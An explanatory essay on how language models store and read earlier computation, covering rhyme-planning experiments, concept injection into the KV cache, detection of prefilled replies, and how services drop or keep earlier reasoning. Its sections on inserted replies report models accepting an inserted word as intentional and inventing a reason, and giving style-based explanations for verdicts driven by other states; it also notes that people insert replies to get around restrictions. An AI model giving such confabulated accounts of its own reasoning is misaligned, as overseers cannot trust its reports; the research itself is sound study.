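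When the correct attribute ranked first among all tokens in the output of an attention step, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state. Attention therefore promoted the attribute over many other candidates instead of only copying a finished answer. The rank in the subject's state comes from a logit-lens reading, so it probably understates how clearly that state represented the attribute.

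One experiment tested whether the enrichment matters by replacing the subject's states with states from earlier layers, so that later positions read the subject as it was before the enrichment. This reduced the rate of extraction by up to 50 percent. The words were the same in both cases, so the drop shows that later positions depend on what the model had computed at the subject. At least half of the extractions still occurred, so the early states or other positions must have carried enough information for those.

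Either explanation could account for the enrichment itself. The association with "Rome" doesn't help predict "stands", the word after "Colosseum", which suggests pre-caching. But in other texts "in Rome" follows "Colosseum", and a model that learned the association from those texts would also compute it in this one.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme makes preparation easier to test for, because the model could choose the rhyming word several tokens before it needs it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". One possibility, which they call improvisation, is that the model looked for a word that rhymes with "grab it" only after reaching "starving".

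To see how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers replaced its feed-forward steps with a more interpretable approximation made up of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They traced back from "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had then activated the features for both words.

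The approximation only suggests a mechanism, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the model itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Since that word comes several tokens later, the effect had to pass through the line break's keys and values.

The stored candidate also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. "Rabbit" promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". Without it, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word in 70 percent of cases, and the rest of the line usually led up to it. For example, after a line ending in "gentle light", injecting "green" made the model write "Upon the meadow's verdant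 green", which doesn't rhyme.

The injections show that a word stored at the line break guides later tokens, but not how often the model stores one on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their features missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The test of different positions also used only one poem.

### Decodable rhymes that have no effect

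Other models don't necessarily use the line break in this way, even if a probe can decode the rhyme there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes with interventions in three families of open models. They trained the probes to predict the rhyming word, which came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, its lead in accuracy grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model.

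Ma and Rui recorded the state at one position while the model processed a line with a different rhyme, and inserted it at the same position in the original run. In Gemma-3-27B, inserting the state at the line break after layer 33 switched the rhyme in 63 percent of samples (95 percent interval 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same insertion had almost no effect at any layer, and they had to change the last word of the first line to switch the rhyme.

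| Model | Evidence of the rhyme at the line break | Effect of changing the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for planned words in about half of the poems | Injected word ended the line in 70% of cases |
| Gemma-3-27B | Probe succeeds | Rhyme switched in up to 63% of samples |
| Qwen3-32B | Probe succeeds | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Probe succeeds | Almost none |

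A probe can succeed even if the model has no plan, because the line break attends to the word before it. The line break's state will contain the rhyme whether or not anything reads it later. The interventions may have failed because the last word of the first line kept its original state, so later positions could have read both states and followed the last word. The result therefore shows that the line break doesn't control the rhyme in these two models, though some later position may still read its state.

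In Gemma-3-27B, changing the state at the last word switches the rhyme in the early layers, but is much less effective from about layer 30, where changing the state at the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that attend from the line break to the last word. Replacing only the information these heads carried from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57 percent of samples, about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state. Replacing the outputs of the top three heads alone had almost no effect.

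Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, had also found that the line break mattered only in some models. In models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they added the average difference between states for two rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight". Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone can't explain this, since Gemma2 9B relied on the line break and Llama-3.1-70B did not.

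Maar and colleagues conclude that even 1B models plan implicitly. Some of their evidence comes from changing the state at the last word of the first line, but this is much like changing the word that the model has to rhyme with, so a model that improvises would also produce a different rhyme. The change in the words before the rhyme is stronger evidence. They took the second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the same models fill in the ending. The models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already made it more likely. Similarly, when they steered the answer to a question from a noun like "eye" to one like "heart", the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. The models therefore prepare for a later word, but most of them could do so by reading the last word of the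 first line again at each new token, without storing a choice of rhyme.

Other studies of smaller models found little planning of rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B improvises when completing the carrot couplet, although it switches between planning and improvising on programming tasks. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models plan little in couplets, even though the larger ones rhyme more than half the time.

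In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When the prompt ended just before the rhyming word, adding a feature for a different word worked at essentially one position, as it had in Claude. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, where the feature could raise the word's probability almost directly. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was much smaller, so a sharp peak at one position is not by itself evidence of planning.

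When Jacopin added the feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the injected word was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. His features may have been unsuitable, because he had selected them for the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had traced theirs back from a finished line. He therefore ran a test without features, in which he replaced the line break's entire state in every layer with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalises and does not claim to have refuted it.

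## Whether models can report states stored at earlier positions

A stored plan can steer later words even if the model cannot report it. Testing whether a model can report a stored state is harder than testing whether the state affects its output, because the model can often infer what it computed by rereading the conversation. Concept injection, used on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the first section, avoids this problem by giving the model an earlier state that it cannot infer from the text.

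### A concept hidden in the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their experiment so that the injected concept could reach the answer only through the KV cache. To get a vector for cats, they ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on prompts asking it to talk about cats and on similar prompts asking it to talk about anything, then took the main direction in which the activations differed between the two sets. Adding this vector during ordinary generation made the model bring up cats unprompted. In the test, they added it in layers 21 to 42 (of 64) while building the cache for a fixed user message and a fixed reply. They then stopped adding the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and began the model's answer with "The answer is". They measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

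Because the text was the same with and without the injection, the model could read the concept only from the cache when it processed the question. If the injection adds the vector to the output of each block it targets, the keys and values in blocks 1 to 21 are unchanged, so the model can first read the concept from the cache in block 22.

With a plain question, an injection hardly raised the probability of "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the first message. It explained how the cache passes on earlier states, cited the number of paths between two positions, and included the abstract of a paper on introspection in Claude. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one. In the logit lens, the difference first appeared around layer 48 and weakened again in the last few layers. The researchers suggest that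 later training may have discouraged such claims, or that the model falls back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar, but they tested neither idea.

The stored states also carried information about which concept had been injected. In a separate test, the researchers injected one of nine concepts and asked the model for its number in a list, which they reshuffled between trials. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Reading the answer at layer 62 with the logit lens, they recovered 1.66 bits under the best of 24 prompts and 1.05 bits with the correct description and the cache document. A general disturbance of the activations could not indicate the right number.

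Under the best prompt, the lens picked the correct concept in 99.9 percent of cases for "programming", 89 percent for "death" and 86 percent for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". Some of the high rates partly reflect a bias toward certain answers. With the cache document, "programming" had a probability of 99.7 percent when it was the correct answer, but it averaged 43 percent across all nine concepts. "Love" reached only 39 percent when it was correct, but that was eight times its average.

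### Controls and prompts

Injections do not appear to make the model more inclined to say "yes" in general. On questions with clear answers, such as whether the Earth is a planet, the probabilities moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. On the question about injection, random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors.

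The controls are less reassuring for questions the model was unsure about. On four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection raised "yes" by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, it shifted answers to these questions more than answers to the question about injection. With the cache document, the shift on the question about injection was 39.1 points, larger than on any control, but part of it could come from the same general effect on uncertain answers.

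The wording of the prompt also greatly affected accuracy. In the following table, accuracy is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so a model unaffected by the injection scores 50 percent.

| Model | Description of the intervention | Added text | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Correct | None | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Correct | Cache document | 69.6% |
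| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Wrong (fine-tuned weights) | Cache document | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Vague | None | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Vague | Meaningless filler | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Correct | None | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Correct | Cache document | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Correct | None | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Correct | Cache document | 37.9% |

The vague version asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient "right now". If "death" is still active in the states the model reads, the model can answer "yes" without detecting anything about its earlier activations. The version with the wrong description weakens a strong reading of the results just as much, because the model scored 84 percent by agreeing that someone had fine-tuned its weights when nobody had.

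In Llama-3.3-70B, the cache document raised the probability of "yes" to 97 percent without any injection. The accuracy of 37.9 percent implies a probability of about 73 percent with an injection, so the injection made the model less likely to report one. When the researchers added a poetic text about salience to the smaller Qwen model's test, the injection also lowered the probability of "yes", which was 47 percent without it. The documents seem to change a model's tendency to say "yes", and not only how well it uses its cache.

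### What a "yes" responds to

The injection test comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which used it on Claude models. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Sometimes the model denied an injection and then brought up the concept, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

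In those trials the vector stayed active while the model answered, so a correct answer did not have to come from the cache. Lindsey also ran a test in which the answer had to come from the cache. He injected a concept only while the model read a sentence, then asked either which word it was thinking about or what the sentence was. All the models did both well above chance, so later positions could read both the concept and the text. The Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

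A correct "yes" in these tests could mean "someone changed my activations" or "something here is unusual". The tests can't separate the two if they include only normal and injected trials, because both statements are then true in exactly the same cases. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a third kind of trial, which used the prompt to push the model towards a concept without directly changing its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies in general.

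Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a prompt also changes the hidden states, so a model could have access to a state and be mistaken only about where it came from. This is a fair point, and in their own experiment even a pure anomaly detector would have to read the cache. But a report that "something is unusual" conveys very little about the state. The test with the numbered list is better evidence that the state's content reaches later positions. Passing it still does not require the model to represent anything about its earlier self, because the concept could persist in the cache and later positions could match it to an item on the list, much as they would match a word in the text.

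Open models are much worse at naming the concept without a list. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, describes work by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that open models often detect an injection but then guess a common word such as "apple". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made similar guesses. Training can improve this considerably. One fine-tuned model cited in the post detected 95.5 percent of injections of new concepts and named 71.2 percent of them, although such training may create an ability the model did not have before.

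*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an injection affects the model's answer. Soon after the injection, some features respond to it and suppress late-layer features that promote a default "no". Removing the directions linked to refusals raised detection in Gemma3-27B from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. These findings could explain why the prompt matters so much and why the signal weakens before the output, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not checked whether Qwen works the same way.

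### Inserted replies

Injected concepts have no natural counterpart, but a model's turn does sometimes contain text the model did not generate. Users and developers can insert such text, and people trying to get around a model's restrictions often do. Lindsey used inserted replies to test whether a model compares the reply in its turn with what it had predicted it would output.

Lindsey asked a model to read an ordinary sentence and name the word that came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude models usually said it was an accident. To answer this way, a model could reread the sentence and infer that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or it could consult states from before the reply that already made other words more likely. It could also do something in between, such as consult states it had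 only partly processed.

Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" on the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted reply, and asked the same question. Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As controls, he injected the vector for a different word, or injected the matching vector after the reply, on the tokens of the question. Neither had the same effect. The model could also still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not overwritten the text.

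The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the model. Injecting at the layer that was best for detecting injected concepts, about two thirds of the way up, had no effect. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. He suggests that certain attention heads may compare the reply (the query) with the expected reply (the key). Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. The comparison used each model's best combination of layer and injection strength, so all of these effects look somewhat larger than they would at a setting chosen in advance.

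This is good evidence that the answer depends on states stored before the reply. It is less clear whether those states were an intention. The injection may have changed what the model took the sentence to be about, making "bread" seem a natural reply when the model reconsidered the question. The model's ability to copy out the sentence doesn't rule this out, since a model can reproduce a sentence's words while representing its topic wrongly.

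### Swapping naturally computed states

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) swapped states that the model had computed itself instead of using artificial vectors. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and prefilled the reply with "Haggis is". After the model finished the answer, it was asked to judge whether someone else had written the opening. For five topics where it reliably detected prefilled openings, it assigned "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

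The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's message with those from an equally long message that asked about haggis directly. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. They also swapped the states of the haggis message into a conversation where the model had freely chosen a different food, and it wrongly reported that its opening had been inserted. They produced this error in all eight topics they tried, though for three they had to vary the timing of the swap.

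Making the swap after the model had finished its reply was enough to flip its verdict. The reply and its keys and values did not change, so the model must have compared them with the user's message only when it gave the verdict. The reply's writing style therefore cannot explain the flip, yet the model cited style when it gave reasons. In one sample transcript without any swap, it correctly identified an inserted opening, explaining that the first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone".

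G. and Lindsey interpret the stored states as the model's intention to write about a certain topic. But the swap replaced the question along with any intention, so the new keys and values include those of the word "haggis" itself in every block. A model that reads the question as a request about haggis will judge an answer about haggis normal and one about pizza odd, even if it never planned an answer. The experiment therefore shows that the verdict depends on what later positions read from the user's message, but it doesn't show that what they read includes a plan.

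G. and Lindsey also found a less explicit kind of recognition. Models were more certain of the next token when reading their own text than when reading another model's. The gap in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters and close to zero at about 2 billion. Part of this gap came from an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was. The swap's effect on the verdict did not come through that measure. When the researchers passed on only the part of the change in the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same. Passing on the rest of the change reproduced the swap's whole effect. A model can therefore react to unexpected text without using that reaction when it reports whose text it is.

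### Clues in the text itself

A correct report of an inserted reply may not depend on stored expectations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected simple choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. They then inserted text in which the model argued for the other option. When asked whether any of its earlier text was inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 percent of these cases, depending on where the text was, and raised no false alarms. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning.

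Foreign style mainly made the models more likely to flag the text, while a foreign preference mainly made them return to their usual answer. Often one reaction occurred without the other. In 28 percent of cases where Opus 4.5 received a false reply from an earlier turn, it went back to its usual preference without flagging the text.

In longer transcripts, some clues were unrelated to the content. The evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them changed the results substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the replies in a set of programming tasks, including most of its own successful ones. An outside reader could use clues like style and formatting just as well, so detection rates alone are weak evidence about whether a model can access stored states.

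### From an injected concept to the reasons for a word

vgel and colleagues argue that if models can detect injected concepts, it stands to reason that they can also access their own naturally occurring activations. If access means only that later positions can read these activations, the architecture already guarantees it for every block but the last. A model that explains why it wrote a word needs more than this. Its explanation would have to depend on the states that led to the word.

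The experiments support the first part of this argument well. They show that an artificial change to stored states can alter a later answer and that, under some prompts, the altered states also reveal which concept was involved. The argument also assumes that models read and report the ordinary causes of their words in the same way, and this premise lacks evidence.

One reason for doubt is that the injections were large and out of place. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the vector in 22 layers at every token of the first turn. If a "yes" comes from detecting anomalies, there would be nothing to detect in a normal conversation, where the states fit the text. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injection raised the rate of positive answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

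Ordinary states also follow from the text and the weights, whereas an injected concept does not. When a model correctly explains an ordinary choice, it may have inferred the explanation from the conversation, as it could for anyone else's text. Singh and colleagues found this problem in earlier work that used examples to teach models to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings predicted such labels as well as the models did. When the researchers used arbitrary labels unrelated to meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

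The experiments also test whether a stored state matches a word, not whether it caused the word. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main test, the words in the first turn were fixed, so the injected concept caused none of them. In the inserted-reply test, Opus 4.1 claimed to have meant "bread" although Lindsey had inserted the word. No improvement in the model's introspection could fully prevent such errors, because the cache does not record whether the software or a user chose a word, as in the earlier "Monday" example. The model can judge only how well the word fits what it had expected, so it will tend to accept a well-chosen insertion and may disown an unlikely word that it produced.

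A preliminary experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used somewhat more natural states. They built the first turn's cache with a version of the model that misbehaved broadly after fine-tuning, then continued with the normal model. The probability of "yes" rose by only 0.8 percentage points on the question about introspection, but by 11.9 points on ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The fine-tuned model's states clearly affected later answers, but the normal model did not report them.

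A direct test would change an internal state that normally influences the model's output while keeping the text fixed. For example, researchers could let a model write a couplet, weaken the planned rhyme "rabbit" at the line break without altering the finished line, and then ask which word it had planned at that point. The answer "rabbit" alone would not show that the model had read its plan, because it could get the word from the finished line. If the answer changed when only the stored plan had changed, that would be evidence that the model was reading the plan. G. and Lindsey's swap comes closest to this test, but it also changed the stored question.

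## Why cached and recomputed activations should be the same

If nobody alters the activations, the text and the weights fully determine the keys and values in the cache. For a model with a causal mask, we can prove this by induction over the blocks, showing that h(s,l) depends only on the weights, the tokens at positions 1 to s, and the position numbers.

```
Start:  h(s,0) is the embedding of token s, so the claim holds for l = 0.

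Step:   Suppose the claim holds for l−1, at every position.
        q(s,l) comes from h(s,l−1).
        k(r,l) and v(r,l) come from h(r,l−1), for each r ≤ s.
        o(s,l) uses nothing else, because its sum stops at s.
        m(s,l) and h(s,l) come from h(s,l−1) and o(s,l).
        So the claim holds for l.
```

Every cache entry at position s is a projection of some h(s,l−1), so the claim covers the whole cache. With W for the weights and x_1 to x_s for the tokens, each block has a fixed function F_l such that

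```
k(s,l), v(s,l) = F_l( W, x_1, ..., x_s )
```

Tokens after s don't appear in this formula, so adding text cannot change an existing entry. A second run over the same tokens applies the same function to the same inputs, so in exact arithmetic it must produce the same entries. In practice, two runs can round differently, so the cached and recomputed entries may match only approximately.

The proof fails without the mask, as in the encoder of the 2017 transformer, where every position attends to the whole sentence. Suppose the first token has a value of 4, and a second token with a value of 0 gets the same attention score. The output at position 1 is 4 before the second token is added and 2 afterward. An encoder would therefore have to recompute its earlier positions whenever the text grew.

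The formula also does not depend on the order in which the software computes the entries, so prefill and decoding produce the same ones. *information flow in transformers* mentions a less efficient alternative to caching, which is to discard everything after each token and process the whole text again. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this produces the same vectors but requires computing 500,500 columns instead of 1,000.

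The proof holds for any step that uses only the same position and earlier ones, including sliding windows, shared key-value heads and recurrent layers. It would not hold if the network used random operations, such as dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Some models use dropout in training, but software turns it off when generating text.

### No information beyond the text

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the first section, the cache of a 128K-token text takes up about 40 GiB. The tokens need 17 bits each, or 272 KiB in total. The cache is about 150,000 times larger, yet anyone who has the weights can rebuild it from the tokens.

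Rebuilding the cache for this text would take about 1.8 × 10^16 arithmetic operations, based on a common estimate of two per parameter per token. A single new position performs about 1.4 × 10^11, so it could not redo the work in its own column. The cache gives it results that it could not compute by itself, even though the text and the weights determine all of them.

Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 100 and keep it secret, and the model replies "Done" without any written reasoning. The stored states may favor some number, but if the conversation is repeated 100 times word for word, the states are the same each time. Randomness enters the model's computation only through the tokens that the software draws, so the model can't have picked different numbers in advance. If it later reveals 37 in some conversations and 42 in others, the difference comes from sampling the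 final answer.

### No mark of authorship

The formula for a cache entry does not depend on who chose the token. The software computes the keys and values for "Monday" in the next decoding step if the model sampled it, or during prefill if a developer inserted it into the model's turn. The tokens up to that point are the same in both cases, so the entries are the same too.

No detector that reads only the cache can get around this, whether it is a probe or the model itself. It can still do well, because the text is evidence. By Bayes' rule,

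```
odds of sampled : inserted  =  prior odds  ×  P(text | model) / P(text | inserter)
```

If half of all replies are insertions, and the model would write "Monday" with a probability of 0.40 and an inserter with 0.01, the odds are 40 to 1 that the model wrote it. For "bread", the probabilities might be 0.0001 and 0.001, so the odds are 10 to 1 that it was inserted. This is why Claude models could disown an inserted "bread" in Lindsey's experiment even though nothing in its cache entries marked it as inserted. If the inserter draws words from the model's own probabilities, the odds are even and the cache doesn't help the model tell who wrote the reply.

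Chat formats contain tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins, and these affect all the cache entries after them. A word in the user's turn therefore gets different entries from the same word in the model's turn. But whoever assembles the prompt decides which turn text goes in, so a reply inserted into the model's turn comes after the same markers as one the model generated.

A service must check outside the network to verify who wrote a text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes such a check for the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer. The API, through which developers' software uses the model, returns this reasoning with an encrypted signature. When the software sends the reasoning back in the next request, the API uses the signature to verify that Claude generated it. Models from Claude 4.6 on also reject requests in which a developer has written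 the beginning of the model's current reply. Neither the signature check nor this restriction gives the model any information about the visible text of its earlier replies.

### A conversation that changes servers

Suppose a server shuts down halfway through a model's long conversation and the cache is lost. A second server with the same weights receives the text, rebuilds the cache by prefill and continues. The user then asks why the model gave a certain answer before the shutdown. Do the new positions read the model's earlier computation, or only a copy of it?

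In practice, cached activations are often discarded and recomputed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company removes prompts from its cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returns to an old session therefore gets a rebuilt cache, even if the same machine handles the new request.

The case for treating a recomputed cache as the earlier computation is that it contains the same numbers as the original, produced by the same function from the same tokens. The model also goes on to use them in the same way. When software moves a cache from one memory chip to another, it also replaces the original with a copy, and we still treat it as the same cache. And if two people work out the same sum in the same way, we usually say they did the same calculation.

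The argument for calling the rebuilt cache a copy is that its states played no part in producing the answer. The first server computed its states before the answer and used them to produce it, while the second server computed its states after the answer existed. If a hardware fault had disturbed the first run and changed a word of the answer, the rebuilt cache would reflect the changed word but not the disturbed state that led to it. The rebuilt cache contains the states the model should have computed while producing this text, which may differ from the ones it did compute.

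Under Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' definition of introspection, a report must depend causally on the state it describes. After the move, the original states can affect the report only through the words they led to. The second server also has the same information as an outsider with the transcript and the weights. A strict reader would therefore say that introspection about the first half ended with the move, although the model's answers are exactly the same as they would have been without the move.

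The two sides disagree about what "its earlier computation" means, and no test of the model's output could settle this because both predict the same output. The causal view has a practical advantage, since it identifies when a rebuilt cache would mislead, namely when something other than the text and the weights affected the first run. The other view has trouble with inserted replies. After the move, the entries for an inserted answer and for a real one have the same kind of history, because prefill computed both from finished text. If a rebuilt cache counts as the model's earlier computation, it is hard to explain why the cache of an inserted answer doesn't.

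### Where the equality breaks down

The proof compares two runs with the same weights, tokens and positions, and without interference from outside.

Weights differ when a provider updates a model between two messages or a user switches models mid-conversation. The second model then processes the first model's words with its own weights, and later positions read the resulting activations. The old cache would usually be useless to the new model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave a model the cache of its fine-tuned version, and no run of the normal model over the same text would have produced those entries.

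The tokens can change even if the text stays the same. Suppose the model writes "Monday" as two tokens, "Mon" and "day", although its vocabulary also has a single token for the word. If the service saves the reply as text and splits it into tokens again for the next request, it will probably get the single token. The new run then has one column where the old run had two, and all the later text shifts one position earlier. A service can avoid this by saving the token IDs.

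Concept injection also makes cached activations differ from recomputed ones. If the researchers had rebuilt the cache from the transcript before asking their question, every injected trial would have become a trial without an injection.

The effect of shifted positions depends on how the model represents word order. Software sometimes fills up the front of a shorter text with empty tokens that the mask hides, so that the same text starts at a later position. If the model adds a position code to each embedding, as in 2017, h(s,0) changes and so may everything computed from it. If the model rotates queries and keys instead, only their relative angle matters:

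| | Query | Key | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions 35 and 30, at 10° per position | 350° | 300° | 50° |
| The same tokens 20 positions earlier | 150° | 100° | 50° |

The attention scores, residual streams and values stay the same in every block. Only the stored keys differ, and the software can correct them by rotating them back 200°. Real models rotate different pairs of entries at different speeds, so each pair needs its own correction. This works only if the visible text before the moved tokens is also the same.

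### What a changed prefix does

A token's prefix is everything before it. Changing one token in the prefix can change the cached keys and values at all later positions, because attention at those positions may have used it. In block 1, however, the values stay the same because they come from each token's own embedding, and the keys stay the same if the token's position is unchanged.

This constraint also applies to services that keep caches between requests. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that a request can reuse earlier processing only for the opening stretch that exactly matches an earlier request, so a change anywhere means recomputing everything after it. There is no separate cache for each file. Changing a setting also changes the prompt if the software writes the setting into it. In an example in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a conversation reuses 1,370 cached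 tokens on its second request. On the third, the developer raises the reasoning limit from 4,000 tokens to 8,000, and the API has to process all 1,370 again.

### When a service removes earlier reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some services leave it out of the prompt for the next turn. In the number game, the model might write "I'll take 42" in its reasoning and then reply "I have a number." The word "number" can then have different entries at different times:

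```
While writing the reply:  F_l( W, question, "I'll take 42", "I have a number" )
After the removal:        F_l( W, question, "I have a number" )
```

The visible reply is the same, but its new cache entries cannot depend on 42. If the user now asks whether the number is even, no position in the cache can supply the answer. The model has to respond as if it had claimed to have a number without choosing one. Its later answers may still be consistent with each other, because it can read the earlier ones, but it settles on a number only as the game goes on.

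In ordinary conversations, less is lost because the reasoning helped determine the words of the answer. If the reply recommends the second of three offers, a new run can read the recommendation and work out good reasons for it, though they may not be the original ones. The rebuilt cache also differs from the original because the reasoning no longer precedes the answer. When asked why it recommended the second offer, the model is in much the same position as one explaining an inserted reply.

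Whether this happens depends on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards keeping the reasoning. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described a conversation as carrying over the visible text and discarding the reasoning tokens. Later documentation, including OpenAI's *Model guidance*, gives a different default for newer models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives the rules for its open models, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* gives the rules for its API.

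| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept by default |
| Anthropic: earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | Removed by default |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 models | Kept by default |
| OpenAI: models before GPT-5.6 | Left out by default |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss | Software should drop it after the final answer |
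| DeepSeek: turns without a tool call | Left out |
| DeepSeek: turns with a tool call | Developers must send it back in all later turns |

A tool call is a request by the model for outside software to do something, such as run a search. The model's turn continues while it waits for the result, and even services that remove old reasoning keep the reasoning from the current turn. The table describes how the companies handle requests from developers, but a chat service built on these models can handle earlier reasoning differently. For example, OpenAI lets developers switch GPT-5.6 to the older behaviour, and recommends this when earlier reasoning is no longer relevant.

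For Claude models that remove thinking blocks, Anthropic says the API processes the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there". Removing the reasoning is different from hiding it from the user. Claude's API never returns the raw reasoning as readable text. It can return a summary written by a separate model, but the reasoning model never receives that summary. The API returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, and on the next request the server decrypts it and puts it into the prompt. Later positions can then read reasoning that the user has never seen.

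A bug in Claude Code showed what can happen when a model's earlier reasoning disappears unexpectedly. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even the current turn's reasoning. It could still read its edits and tool calls, but it continued, as Anthropic wrote, "increasingly without memory of why" it had made them. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

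This is not a controlled comparison, because Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning that March, and complaints about the two changes overlapped. Each removal also changed the prefix of all the text after it, so the service could no longer reuse its cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

### Old reasoning behind a new prefix

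A developer can also keep the reasoning and change what came before it. Suppose a model reasoned about a request under an instruction to be cautious, and the developer replaces that instruction with one to be bold. The words of the reasoning stay the same, but the model recomputes all their entries under the new instruction. The resulting state never occurred in the original conversation.

Anthropic's newest models restrict editing the conversation before a block of reasoning. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that the API checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before the block are the same as when the reasoning was produced. If they aren't, the API returns an error, or removes the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other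 models. Its main purpose is to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Without the check, a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block and get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

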